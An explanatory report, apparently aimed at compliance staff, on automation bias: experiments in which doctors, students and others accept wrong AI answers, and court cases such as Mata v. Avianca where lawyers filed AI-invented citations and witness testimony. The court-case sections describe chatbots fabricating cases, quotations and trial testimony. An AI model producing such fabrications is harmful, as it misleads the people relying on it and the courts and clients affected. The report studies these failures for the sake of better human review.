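Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They asked for advice less often when they had the choice, and their accuracy with the AI rose to between 14% and 17%, but they still declined far too rarely. In the last experiment, paid participants with the AI lost about six and a half cents per question on average, compared with less than a cent for those without it. They would have lost nothing by writing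 "I don't know" for all six questions.

This answers the objection only in part. The participants did not know the AI was unreliable, and nothing in the experiment revealed it. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried some of the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so a person used to good models had some reason for optimism. The experiment also does not show whether people stop admitting ignorance when the AI is usually right, which the researchers say remains untested.

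The experiment does show that people gave up knowledge they had. The group with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, with correct answers falling from 27.5% to 9.2%, so the AI must have replaced about two in three correct answers with wrong ones. Some of those people had presumably seen the film and remembered the detail. Their general trust in AI was enough to override a memory, even though they had no evidence that AI was good at this kind of question.

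For compliance staff, the fall in "I don't know" answers may be the more worrying result. An officer who admits to not knowing will usually ask outside counsel, the regulator or a colleague who handles that type of licence, but one who has a plausible answer has no obvious reason to ask anyone. However, answering film trivia with ten cents at stake is very different from making a compliance decision that could affect a career. Shaw was similarly careful about his own experiments, which he called "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

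### Whether expertise protects

Professionals know more than the people in these experiments and have more to lose. Most trials that gave professionals faulty answers from a language model have involved doctors.

In a randomised trial in 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time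 in the group given errors and 90.5% of the time in the other group.

Only half of the cases had errors, so these averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation. If accuracy on the three cases without errors was unaffected, the first-choice diagnosis on the other three was right about 62% of the time, a drop of nearly 29 points. The effect was probably larger still among physicians who read the bad advice, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. Even so, the physicians got most of the cases with errors right, which is much better than the puzzle-solvers did.

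Both groups in the trial had AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, which is consistent with the earlier finding that experience partly protected radiologists.

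In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but did not measurably improve those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. The people who benefit most from such a tool may therefore be the least able to notice when it misleads them. On a compliance team, these would be new hires, or experienced staff dealing with an unfamiliar country's rules.

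#### When the wrong answer has a citation

Of these experiments, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) most closely resembles how people use legal AI tools. The researchers recorded what happened when an AI system made its own errors, rather than planting any. The system used retrieval-augmented generation and showed its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries, most of them fully qualified, each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then read the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

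Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the tool. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (about 65%).

That average combines two very different rates. The physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

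These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A physician who was already wavering may have been readier to see support in a source. Even so, the split is too large to dismiss, and it concerns the check that employers recommend to anyone using an AI tool, which is opening the source to see whether it supports the answer. The physicians' checks worked well overall, because the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the raters found a supporting source and 66% of the time when they did not. The checks failed when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. A compliance officer could be misled in the same way by an outdated rule, or by a section whose exception is somewhere else.

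Chanda and colleagues argue that this pattern is not automation bias, because people with that bias would almost never resist wrong advice. That standard is too strict, since a tendency need not appear every time, and giving up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases looks like a tendency.

The design also probably flatters the physicians, since it made them answer before they saw the AI's view. Most people who put a question to a legal AI tool have not written down their own answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research at Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a judgment. (Making people answer first is one form of cognitive forcing, a remedy that researchers have also tested for its own sake.)

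#### A trial with very little harm

Pathologists did much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In this crossover trial, the same pathologists read cases with and without AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Accuracy fell after AI help in 32 readings, and only 12 of those, or one for every ten wrong predictions, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

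The number was probably low for two reasons. The AI was wrong only 2.3% of the time, compared with half the time in the puzzle experiments, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. They could also see the tissue, which is the evidence that settles the question, whereas a compliance officer reading an AI answer often has only the passages the AI selected. The result is still a useful corrective to the planted-error trials, which have much higher error rates than a good tool. Those trials measure how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how often people encounter one in ordinary work.

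### Consultants, accountants and teachers

In the best-known early experiment with office workers, from 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4 (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*). On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better work. On one task, chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely than those without AI to reach the correct answer. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the boundary between the two kinds of task has moved. But the consultants had difficulty telling which kind of task they were doing, and people had the same difficulty with the film questions three years later.

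Like compliance staff, accountants and auditors apply written standards to an organisation's facts, so they are a closer comparison than doctors. No published trial appears to have given accountants or auditors deliberately wrong AI answers. The closest experiments tested how they treat sound advice, and found that they relied on it too little.

In one experiment, described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors assessed a discount rate that a client's management had proposed for valuing an asset. The rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist told every auditor so. The researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI. Some auditors first wrote about their weakest professional skills, which often included digital ones. According to Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, auditors who feel inadequate in their AI skills respond defensively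 and give less weight to good advice based on AI. They may then accept an aggressive valuation because they distrust the tool that flagged it.

Financial managers can be more persuaded by evidence from AI than by evidence from a person. In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, managers responded to an auditor's recommendation about the value of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. The difference was about $1 million for the patent in the example.

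Neither experiment gives a detection rate, because the advice wasn't wrong. They show that people's feelings about AI can lead them to give the same evidence more or less weight. A firm that warns its staff about automation bias could end up with auditors who ignore good advice, and the training would still look successful if the firm measured only how many errors they caught.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment that tested whether teachers in Greece miss an AI's errors more often than a colleague's. Researchers showed the teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade, and told some that an AI had assigned it and others that a fellow teacher had. Teachers corrected overly generous grades at similar rates under both labels, although the direction of the error did matter. Most of the medical trials lack this comparison, so some of the apparent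 deference to AI in them may be ordinary reluctance to redo someone else's work.

### Judges and risk scores

The best evidence against widespread over-reliance comes from courts. Some American judges receive a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score uses facts such as age and criminal history to estimate how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of such scores and found no sign that judges treat them as a shortcut. Judges often override the recommendations. One study of sentencing found that the scores influenced judges less over time, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce.

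The review gives most weight to the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the score in only some cases. They followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but seeing the score did not significantly change how often they released people who went on to reoffend, or how often they were too strict with people who did not.

A null result like this could hide good and bad effects that cancel out, and a 70% agreement rate is weak evidence by itself of how much the judges relied on the tool, because they would have made many of the same decisions anyway. The case against over-reliance is stronger because an analysis of the tool found that its recommendations had a higher error rate than the judges' own decisions. The judges' decisions did not get worse, as they should have if the judges had simply followed the recommendations.

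Judges also had good reason to be sceptical. The pretrial tools in one systematic review scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale often used to rate such tools, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most are old-fashioned statistical formulas, some with only a handful of inputs. In a study of 62 judges, a minority beat the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked.

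This reassurance does not extend to written answers about rules, because a score serves a different purpose. It gives the judge one number about one part of the decision. She knows roughly what went into it and can see for herself what did not, such as the defendant's remorse or the details of the charge. She still has to do most of the work, which is to weigh the number against everything else and reach a decision.

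A written answer from a language model looks finished. It states a conclusion about the user's own question, gives reasons for it and often cites sources, and the user can paste it into a file. The reasons can change a reader's mind in a way that a bare number can't. The answer doesn't list the facts and rules that the model left out. Marcoccia and colleagues write that a page of search results may show sources that disagree, which can make people pause, whereas a chatbot gives one decisive answer.

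Fluent prose cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists who rated mammograms saw only a suggested category, with no argument attached, and many still followed it when it was wrong. The judges' position may have protected them as much as the format did. They decide cases under their own names, have wide discretion, and were forming a view of the defendant before any score could replace it.

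Compliance departments use both scores and reasoned answers. An officer who sees that software has rated a customer "72 out of 100" for money-laundering risk is in a position similar to the judge's, and the court evidence gives some reason to think she will use her own judgment. When she asks whether an overnight balance requires notice to the regulator, her position is closer to that of the dermatologists with their cited sources. To separate the effect of the format from that of the job, researchers would need to give the same people the same wrong conclusion, sometimes as a score and sometimes as a reasoned memo.

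## Trials of law students and lawyers working with AI

Studies of AI in legal work have mostly measured the quality of the finished document rather than how many of the AI's errors the writer caught. Most participants have been law students, who cost far less to recruit than lawyers. These trials are still relevant to catching errors, because someone who doesn't understand a rule can't tell when an AI answer misstates it. The most careful of them tested whether using AI weakens people's understanding of the rules.

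### The Minnesota trial

In the autumn of 2025, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, professors at the University of Minnesota Law School, ran a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year students. They published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. The students used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model.

In the American Arbitration Association's May 2026 interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said his team had expected students who used AI to digest the law to write better summaries at first, then to struggle once they had to reason without it.

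Every student played a junior associate working on one assignment about servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions on goods that also bind later owners. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's review that quotes the paper at length, describes the four tasks.

| Task | Time limit | Who used AI | What students had in front of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo summarising the rule | 75 minutes | Half the students | Five legal sources |
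| Answer six multiple-choice questions | 10 minutes | Nobody | Nothing |
| Write a memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | Nobody | Their own first memo |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone | Their own second memo |

In the first task, students in the AI group uploaded the sources and asked Gemini for a summary of the rule. They were then told to read the sources, check the summary against them and ask follow-up questions. The trial therefore tested AI combined with an instruction to check, which may be better practice than in many offices.

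Using AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%, according to *Research Insights*, the University of Minnesota Law School's own summary. In an article on the trial, the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that the average student without AI ranked at the 25th percentile for quality and the average student with AI at the 71st.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too little time to absorb the sources and write a memo, so the students without AI had to read in a hurry. One of the professors replied that the sources ran to only 12 pages, that the team had tested the time limit beforehand, and that students without AI took 69.46 minutes on average. That average doesn't fully answer the objection, because it is so close to the limit that many students may have worked until time ran out. But the professor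 also said that the team wanted time to be a constraint, as it is in practice, and compliance staff who have to read a new rule before a product launch would probably agree.

#### Did using AI weaken understanding?

On the closed-book questions, the two groups averaged 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six. A six-question test could miss a modest loss of understanding, but the professors had predicted a loss and found no sign of one. The students who had used AI for the first memo then wrote better second memos, even though nobody had AI for that task.

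Schwarcz thinks the advantage clearly arose because AI helped students understand the rule, and they kept that understanding when they no longer had AI. As evidence, he points out that the advantage disappears once the analysis accounts for the quality of each student's first memo.

Better notes would explain this result equally well. Students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used AI were working from a better summary of the law. In the closed-book test, when nobody had notes, the groups did equally well, so the evidence of deeper understanding is rather weak. Similarly, a compliance officer can check a new AI answer against a summary of the notification rules, but only while she has the summary, and the check is reliable only if the summary is right.

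The trial provides little evidence about how well students catch Gemini's errors. The professors gave the students all the sources they needed, so they did not have to search beyond these for laws Gemini had left out, which is the hardest part of checking.

Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that the AI did not hallucinate more than the humans in this closed task, and concludes that verification works when someone does it. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because a model summarising 12 pages of text is unlikely to invent much. The memos may have been clean because there were few fabrications to catch.

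Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that the professors advise lawyers to use AI only where they can assess and explain its reasoning, and only for narrow, well-defined parts of a project. Yet the large improvement in the first memo came on a subject chosen to be unfamiliar to the students, who could assess the output because they had a short, complete set of sources. A compliance team could copy this by having a specialist assemble the relevant provisions before anyone asks the AI to summarise them.

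### When AI revision makes good work worse

In the last task, every student had 20 minutes to improve the second memo with Gemini. According to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, the weakest memos gained nearly two points and the strongest lost up to eight. Midwest Frontier AI quotes a passage from the paper that describes "a modest deterioration" in many cases. The gap between strong and weak students narrowed, but their ranking stayed much the same.

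As a possible explanation, Schwarcz speculates that the students were tired after almost three hours of work and had little time left. He also suggests that AI can subtly change carefully chosen wording, and that writers easily overlook imprecision in their own text because they know what they meant.

Suppose a compliance officer writes, "No notice is required if every customer's balance returns to zero by midnight," and an AI revises this to, "Notice is generally not required for temporary balances." The revision sounds more professional but omits the condition that made the original correct. Someone who knows the rule may mentally fill in the condition without noticing that it is missing.

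If Schwarcz is right, good writers who were tired and rushed accepted changes that damaged memos they had just finished, even though they knew the material well. That would be the closest the trial came to measuring error detection.

However, everyone used AI for the revision, so the trial cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of revising in a hurry. Some of the narrowing could also be a statistical artefact. The highest-scoring memos have usually had some luck with the grading, so they tend to score lower the second time even if their quality hasn't changed, and the lowest-scoring memos likewise tend to score higher. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the change was due to Gemini.

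Earlier trials with GPT-4 found a similar narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz) found that the least skilled students improved most on the tasks where AI helped. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students law school exams and found that GPT-4 helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. Its effect depended heavily on the student's starting skill.

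Schwarcz says that newer tools have since helped strong students too, so he suspects that something about rushed revision caused the losses in 2025. For now, a simple precaution is to finish the AI editing early enough to compare the two versions line by line.

### Two AI tools on six legal tasks

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025, is the earlier trial in which newer tools helped strong students. It compared work done with two AI tools and work done without any. One was Vincent AI, a legal product from vLex that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The other was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Both versions date from 2024, so the results are better evidence of how people work with AI than of what current tools can do.

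The 127 participants were students at Minnesota and the University of Michigan, and all received training in using AI first. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes assignments typical of a lawyer's first or second year:

- an email to a client
- a legal memo for a partner
- an analysis of a complaint
- a non-disclosure agreement
- a motion to consolidate cases
- a persuasive letter

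Each student did two of the assignments with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI. Graders marked the work without knowing which tool, if any, the student had used.

Students produced better work with AI on four of the six tasks, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of Michigan's law school. Schwarcz and colleagues found statistically significant productivity gains on five of the six, ranging from 50% to 130%. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, an experiment with 206 law students, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues found that a simpler form of help, AI-generated highlighting, cut task time by 30%.

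Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* reports that AI made the work clearer, better organised and more professional, but that the results for accuracy were mixed. A manager with ten memos to approve may well take clear, orderly writing as a sign that the author was careful, even though AI can make careless work read that way.

#### Hallucinations in the finished work

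Minnesota Law also reports that Vincent AI "drove down the number of hallucinations", but the published paper's abstract makes the weaker claim that the tool "avoids introducing more hallucinations". The weaker claim is safer to rely on, and it still supports using retrieval, since students got the benefits of AI without adding false statements to their work.

The number of false statements left in a memo does not measure how well the student checked, because it also depends on how many the tool produced. Suppose one tool produces four false statements and the student removes one, while another produces twelve and the student removes nine. Both memos contain three false statements, but the first student caught 25% of the errors and the second caught 75%. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would have to compare the AI's original output with what each student handed in.

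Schwarcz argues in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that what matters is whether lawyers using AI outperform comparable lawyers who do not. That is the right question for a firm deciding whether to buy the tool. But a firm that tells its regulator that a person reviews every AI answer also needs to know whether the review catches errors, because good average results could come entirely from the quality of the tool.

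### How lawyers and professors rate AI text

Lawyers often say they distrust AI, which might make them alert to its errors. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, asked 75 lawyers and law students to rate the correctness and language of legal documents labelled as written by a person or by AI. The participants clearly preferred the documents they believed a person had written.

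In a Stanford study by Salinas and other researchers (2026), law professors supplied 40 questions about contract law and wrote short answers to some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the course textbook, also wrote answers. The professors then read pairs of anonymous answers and picked the better one in each pair.

The professors chose the AI answer 75% of the time in the study, which involved 14 law schools, according to Reuters' *AI “beats” law professors in Stanford tutoring study*. They also flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to students' learning (Stanford University, 2026). The researchers had matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so longer or tidier answers do not explain the preference.

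Together, the two studies suggest that distrustful lawyers are reacting more to the AI label than to the text. The comparison is rough, since the readers, documents and AI models all differed. But if it holds, this distrust is little help in checking answers, because a reader who distrusts everything labeled as AI marks down correct answers as well as wrong ones.

The label identifying AI as the source also tends to disappear in an office. When a compliance officer pastes an AI answer into a memo and signs it, the head of compliance sees a colleague's advice and loses any protection that came from knowing the source.

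Each flag records a professor's opinion that an answer could do harm, so 3.5% is not an error rate for AI. The professors were also judging material they teach, while people often ask AI about law they don't know. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* that lawyers, especially junior ones, struggle to understand AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them.

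Sarath Sanga, a co-author of the Stanford study, defends the use of expert preferences because legal questions often have no single right answer. That is reasonable for a classroom discussion of contract doctrine. But many compliance questions do have a single right answer, such as how many days' notice a firm must give, and looking it up is much more reliable than asking which answer an expert prefers.

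### When students say they check

John and colleagues tested three AI tools on Indian contract law and surveyed 380 Indian law students. About 53% of the students said they cross-checked AI output only "sometimes". This is some evidence of how often future lawyers check AI answers, although it is self-reported.

Knowing the risk of punishment was evidently not enough to make the students check every time. About 82% knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court can lead to proceedings for contempt of court. If every student answered both questions, at least 34% knew about this risk and still checked only sometimes. Training might help, but 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

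Students who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations scored 4.2 out of 5 for how often they checked citations by hand, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The researchers suggest that students start checking after AI has misled them. The causation may be reversed, because students who rarely look up citations will rarely discover that one is fake. Some of the 21% who reported never seeing a fabricated citation may have seen several without recognizing them.

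John and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first. They also recruited whichever students were available, so the percentages may not hold for Indian law students in general. The difference between 4.2 and 2.8 is still worth testing, since an employer could easily show new staff a few convincing fakes and see whether they check more afterwards. This would test only whether they look up citations.

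### The missing test of practising lawyers

Courts and regulators expect practising lawyers and compliance staff to check AI legal answers, but no published study appears to have planted errors in such answers and measured how many of them these professionals caught. Shaw and Nave reported a comparable figure for people solving puzzles, who rejected about one wrong answer in five.

When a lawyer certifies that she has reviewed a filing, the certificate shows that a review took place, but Williams points out that whether the review was effective "depends on unmeasured failure rates". The lawyer also has to decide where to spend her reviewing time without knowing which kinds of error the tool tends to make on that task.

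The existing trials offer only indirect hints about how often students catch AI errors. A detection rate can't be calculated from them because the researchers did not track which errors each student saw and what the student did with them. The trials do show that students can use AI on an unfamiliar subject without an obvious loss of understanding, provided they have the sources, and that their work often improves. The revision results suggest that even good students let damaging changes through when they are tired.

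It is unclear whether experienced lawyers would do better or worse than students. Schwarcz considers his students comparable to lawyers in their first or second year, and predicts that senior lawyers would benefit more from AI because they already spend much of their time judging other people's drafts. That is plausible, but senior lawyers also have less time for each document, and experience only partly protected the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

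A useful test would give lawyers or compliance staff AI answers to questions from their own field. Most would be correct, but a few would contain a known error, such as a misread section or a missing exception. Researchers would record which sources each person opened and how many correct answers they rejected. A comparison group would answer the same questions without AI.

Such a trial is difficult mainly because it needs many participants. If 100 lawyers each reviewed ten answers, one of them wrong, the study would contain 100 planted errors. If the lawyers caught half, the uncertainty range for the catch rate would be about 40% to 60%. With the errors split equally among five types, there would be only 20 of each, and the range for any one type would widen to roughly 28% to 72%. Planting more errors in each batch would give more precise estimates, but it would also make the tool look unreliable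 and the reviewers more wary.

Schwarcz says he has not yet run his trials with practising lawyers because of the cost, since he would need around 100 of them for three hours each. At an assumed rate of $400 an hour, that comes to $120,000, which is a lot for a law professor. But a large firm or a software vendor could pay it, and a firm could start with a smaller test on its own staff.

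## Court sanctions for invented citations, from Mata v. Avianca to 2026

When a lawyer files a brief that cites a case that doesn't exist, the judge usually demands an explanation, often under oath. The resulting records are the most detailed public evidence of how professionals come to miss AI errors. They concern litigators, and those explaining themselves had good reason to call the error an honest mistake. But some records also include emails, drafts and chat logs from before anyone was in trouble.

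### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the response, and Peter LoDuca, a lawyer at the same firm, signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers in June 2023 and described in his opinion, *Mata v. Avianca*, what each of them had checked.

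Schwartz's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a "super search engine". He told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, then asked for supporting cases and then for more, and ChatGPT invented them. LoDuca read the finished document for flow and grammar and signed it under penalty of perjury. He didn't look up any of the cases or ask about the research, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

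Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded the reply without reading it to Schwartz, who read it but did nothing. Schwartz had searched for the full text of one case, *Varghese*, and not found it, although it is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one. He told the judge how he had explained the missing cases to himself: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get."

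The court ran its own search, could not find several of the cases either, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce nine decisions. LoDuca got more time by saying he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. He then signed an affidavit, also written by Schwartz, that attached copies or excerpts of eight of the nine. The *Varghese* excerpt should have alarmed any careful reader. It starts with a claim over one man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. Another of the decisions cites itself as precedent. The clerk of the appeals court named on *Varghese* confirmed that the ruling was not authentic. On May 25, ten weeks after Avianca's reply, Schwartz admitted that ChatGPT had produced the cases.

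LoDuca's failure was neglect that came from relying on a colleague. Schwartz comes closer to automation bias in the strict sense, because he had evidence against the AI's output and explained it away. But Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, and he called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz still couldn't imagine that the AI could invent cases before the court threatened sanctions in May. Castel's doubt seems justified for late April, when Schwartz knew that the court had failed to find the cases. Schwartz's state of mind in March is harder to judge, because he had already put the cases into a court filing and so had a reason to keep believing in them apart from trust in the software.

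Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, he would not have sanctioned them if they had immediately admitted what they had done.

### Lacey v. State Farm

*Lacey v. State Farm* involved two large legal teams, AI tools built for lawyers, and a judge who noticed the citation problem within hours. The parties disagreed over which documents State Farm could withhold, so Michael Wilner, a retired judge the court had appointed to handle such disputes, asked both sides for short briefs. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published his sanctions order with sworn statements from three of the plaintiff's lawyers, which show how the text moved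 between them.

1. **April 9, 2025.** Trent Copeland, a partner at the firm Ellis George, was preparing for another trial. He emailed his colleagues an outline with case citations. He had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google's Gemini to prepare it, but did not tell them.
2. **April 11.** Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, circulated a draft based on the outline. He checked the cases he had found himself on Westlaw. He did not check Copeland's, because he had once worked at Copeland's firm, knew its standards and believed someone there had already done so.
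3. **April 12 and 13.** Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, gave general comments. Copeland said that his firm would finalise and file the brief, and Keech presumed that this would include a citation check.
4. **April 14.** Copeland's firm filed the brief around noon. Copeland assumed that the citation check had already happened.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Copeland could not say whether an AI tool had made the errors or whether he had introduced some while copying out his notes.

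Wilner found the brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, so he looked up its cases on Westlaw. He could not find one of them, *Booth v. Allstate*, or a long quotation that the brief attributed to another case. He emailed the lawyers about both at around four that afternoon, and by about six they had filed a new version without either. Vahedy checked the replacement text and told Wilner that the two references had been "inadvertently included".

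The new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors. When Wilner demanded a full explanation, the lawyers checked every citation. They found another case that appeared not to exist, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, and quotations that were not in the real cases cited for them. They may still have missed an error, because all three sworn statements put the replacement passage on page 477 of the published decision, while Wilner had found it on page 483.

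Keech said he had been confident that the trouble was limited to the two items in Wilner's email, and had thought the filing system had probably caused it. This was a serious error of reasoning, because Wilner had only looked up some cases that interested him and had not audited the brief. Once the lawyers knew that one case was invented, they knew that nobody had opened it, and they should have suspected every other citation from the same source. A compliance manager who learns that one paragraph of a memo misquotes a regulation should likewise suspect the rest of the memo.

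Nothing in the record shows a lawyer reading a source and then trusting the AI over it, so this was not automation bias in the strict sense. Copeland neglected to double-check sources, although he had read the State Bar's guidance on AI and understood that he had to. The K&L Gates lawyers relied on a colleague and did not know that AI was involved. Their firm blocked CoCounsel for anyone without training, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access, but the AI's research still reached them in an email from a partner they respected. A compliance department that restricts AI tools has the same gap if it accepts memos from outside counsel or other teams without asking how they were prepared.

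Wilner struck the briefs, refused to make the insurer release the documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, most of it to cover his own fees for dealing with the problem. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, because he accepted their apologies as sincere.

### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

Most sanctions cases are about invented law, but in September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court dealt with one about invented facts. Stephen Aarons, the lawyer appealing Oscar Sandoval's murder conviction, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials. He presumed that it would produce "a bulletproof summary", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

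The brief Aarons filed contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three other people, including an account of threats by the defendant, and misrepresented two of the New Mexico Supreme Court's own decisions. *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), a summary of the order by the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that Aarons admitted that he had not verified the facts or the law before signing. He also did not tell his client about the errors or the contempt proceedings.

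Aarons was neglectful. He plainly trusted ChatGPT too much, but there is no sign that he compared its summary with the transcript and preferred the summary. Internet for Lawyers, a legal training company, credits the court with discovering the false testimony.

The case also weakens the common reassurance that AI invents much less when the user supplies the documents. That was probably true of the 12 pages of sources in the Minnesota trial, but trial transcripts are far longer. A compliance officer who asks AI to summarise months of interview notes or customer emails is doing something closer to what Aarons did. She would also have more trouble spotting errors than someone checking case law, because no public database lists the people who gave interviews in an internal investigation.

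### Signing what someone else wrote

American courts often let a lawyer from another state appear in a single case (*pro hac vice*) if a locally admitted lawyer joins them. The local lawyer may do little except advise on court rules and file documents. Cases with local counsel are therefore a good test of how much a second lawyer's signature protects against invented citations.

In one such case, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct over a brief, filed the year before, that contained legal authorities invented by AI. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the court discovered the invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of the lawyers but not on the third, the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility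 for its errors.

He failed by relying on colleagues, and the deadline made this worse. The leniency is understandable, since he had little time and did not make excuses, but the case also shows how weak last-minute review is. Someone who gets a finished document shortly before it is due can correct the formatting but can hardly repeat the research. Compliance staff who must approve a product on the afternoon of its launch have the same problem. Reviewers in that position need the power to delay the filing or the launch.

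Other judges have been stricter. In an Oregon family dispute over a winery, a visiting lawyer filed a brief with more than 20 fake citations and quotations. The court dismissed the case and fined the lawyer $15,500. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that the judge then ordered the local lawyer to pay 15% of $94,704 in costs and fees, or about $14,200, for failing to participate meaningfully.

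Adding more signatures doesn't solve the problem. *Judge Issues Public Admonition* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) describes another case, in which five lawyers signed two documents with false citations and all five admitted they had not verified the cases. The judge held all of them responsible. Each may have assumed that the other four had checked. Skitka similarly found that a second person at the display in the flight simulator did not reduce errors. A firm that wants citations checked should name one person to do it and record which sources that person opened.

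### How much the readers catch

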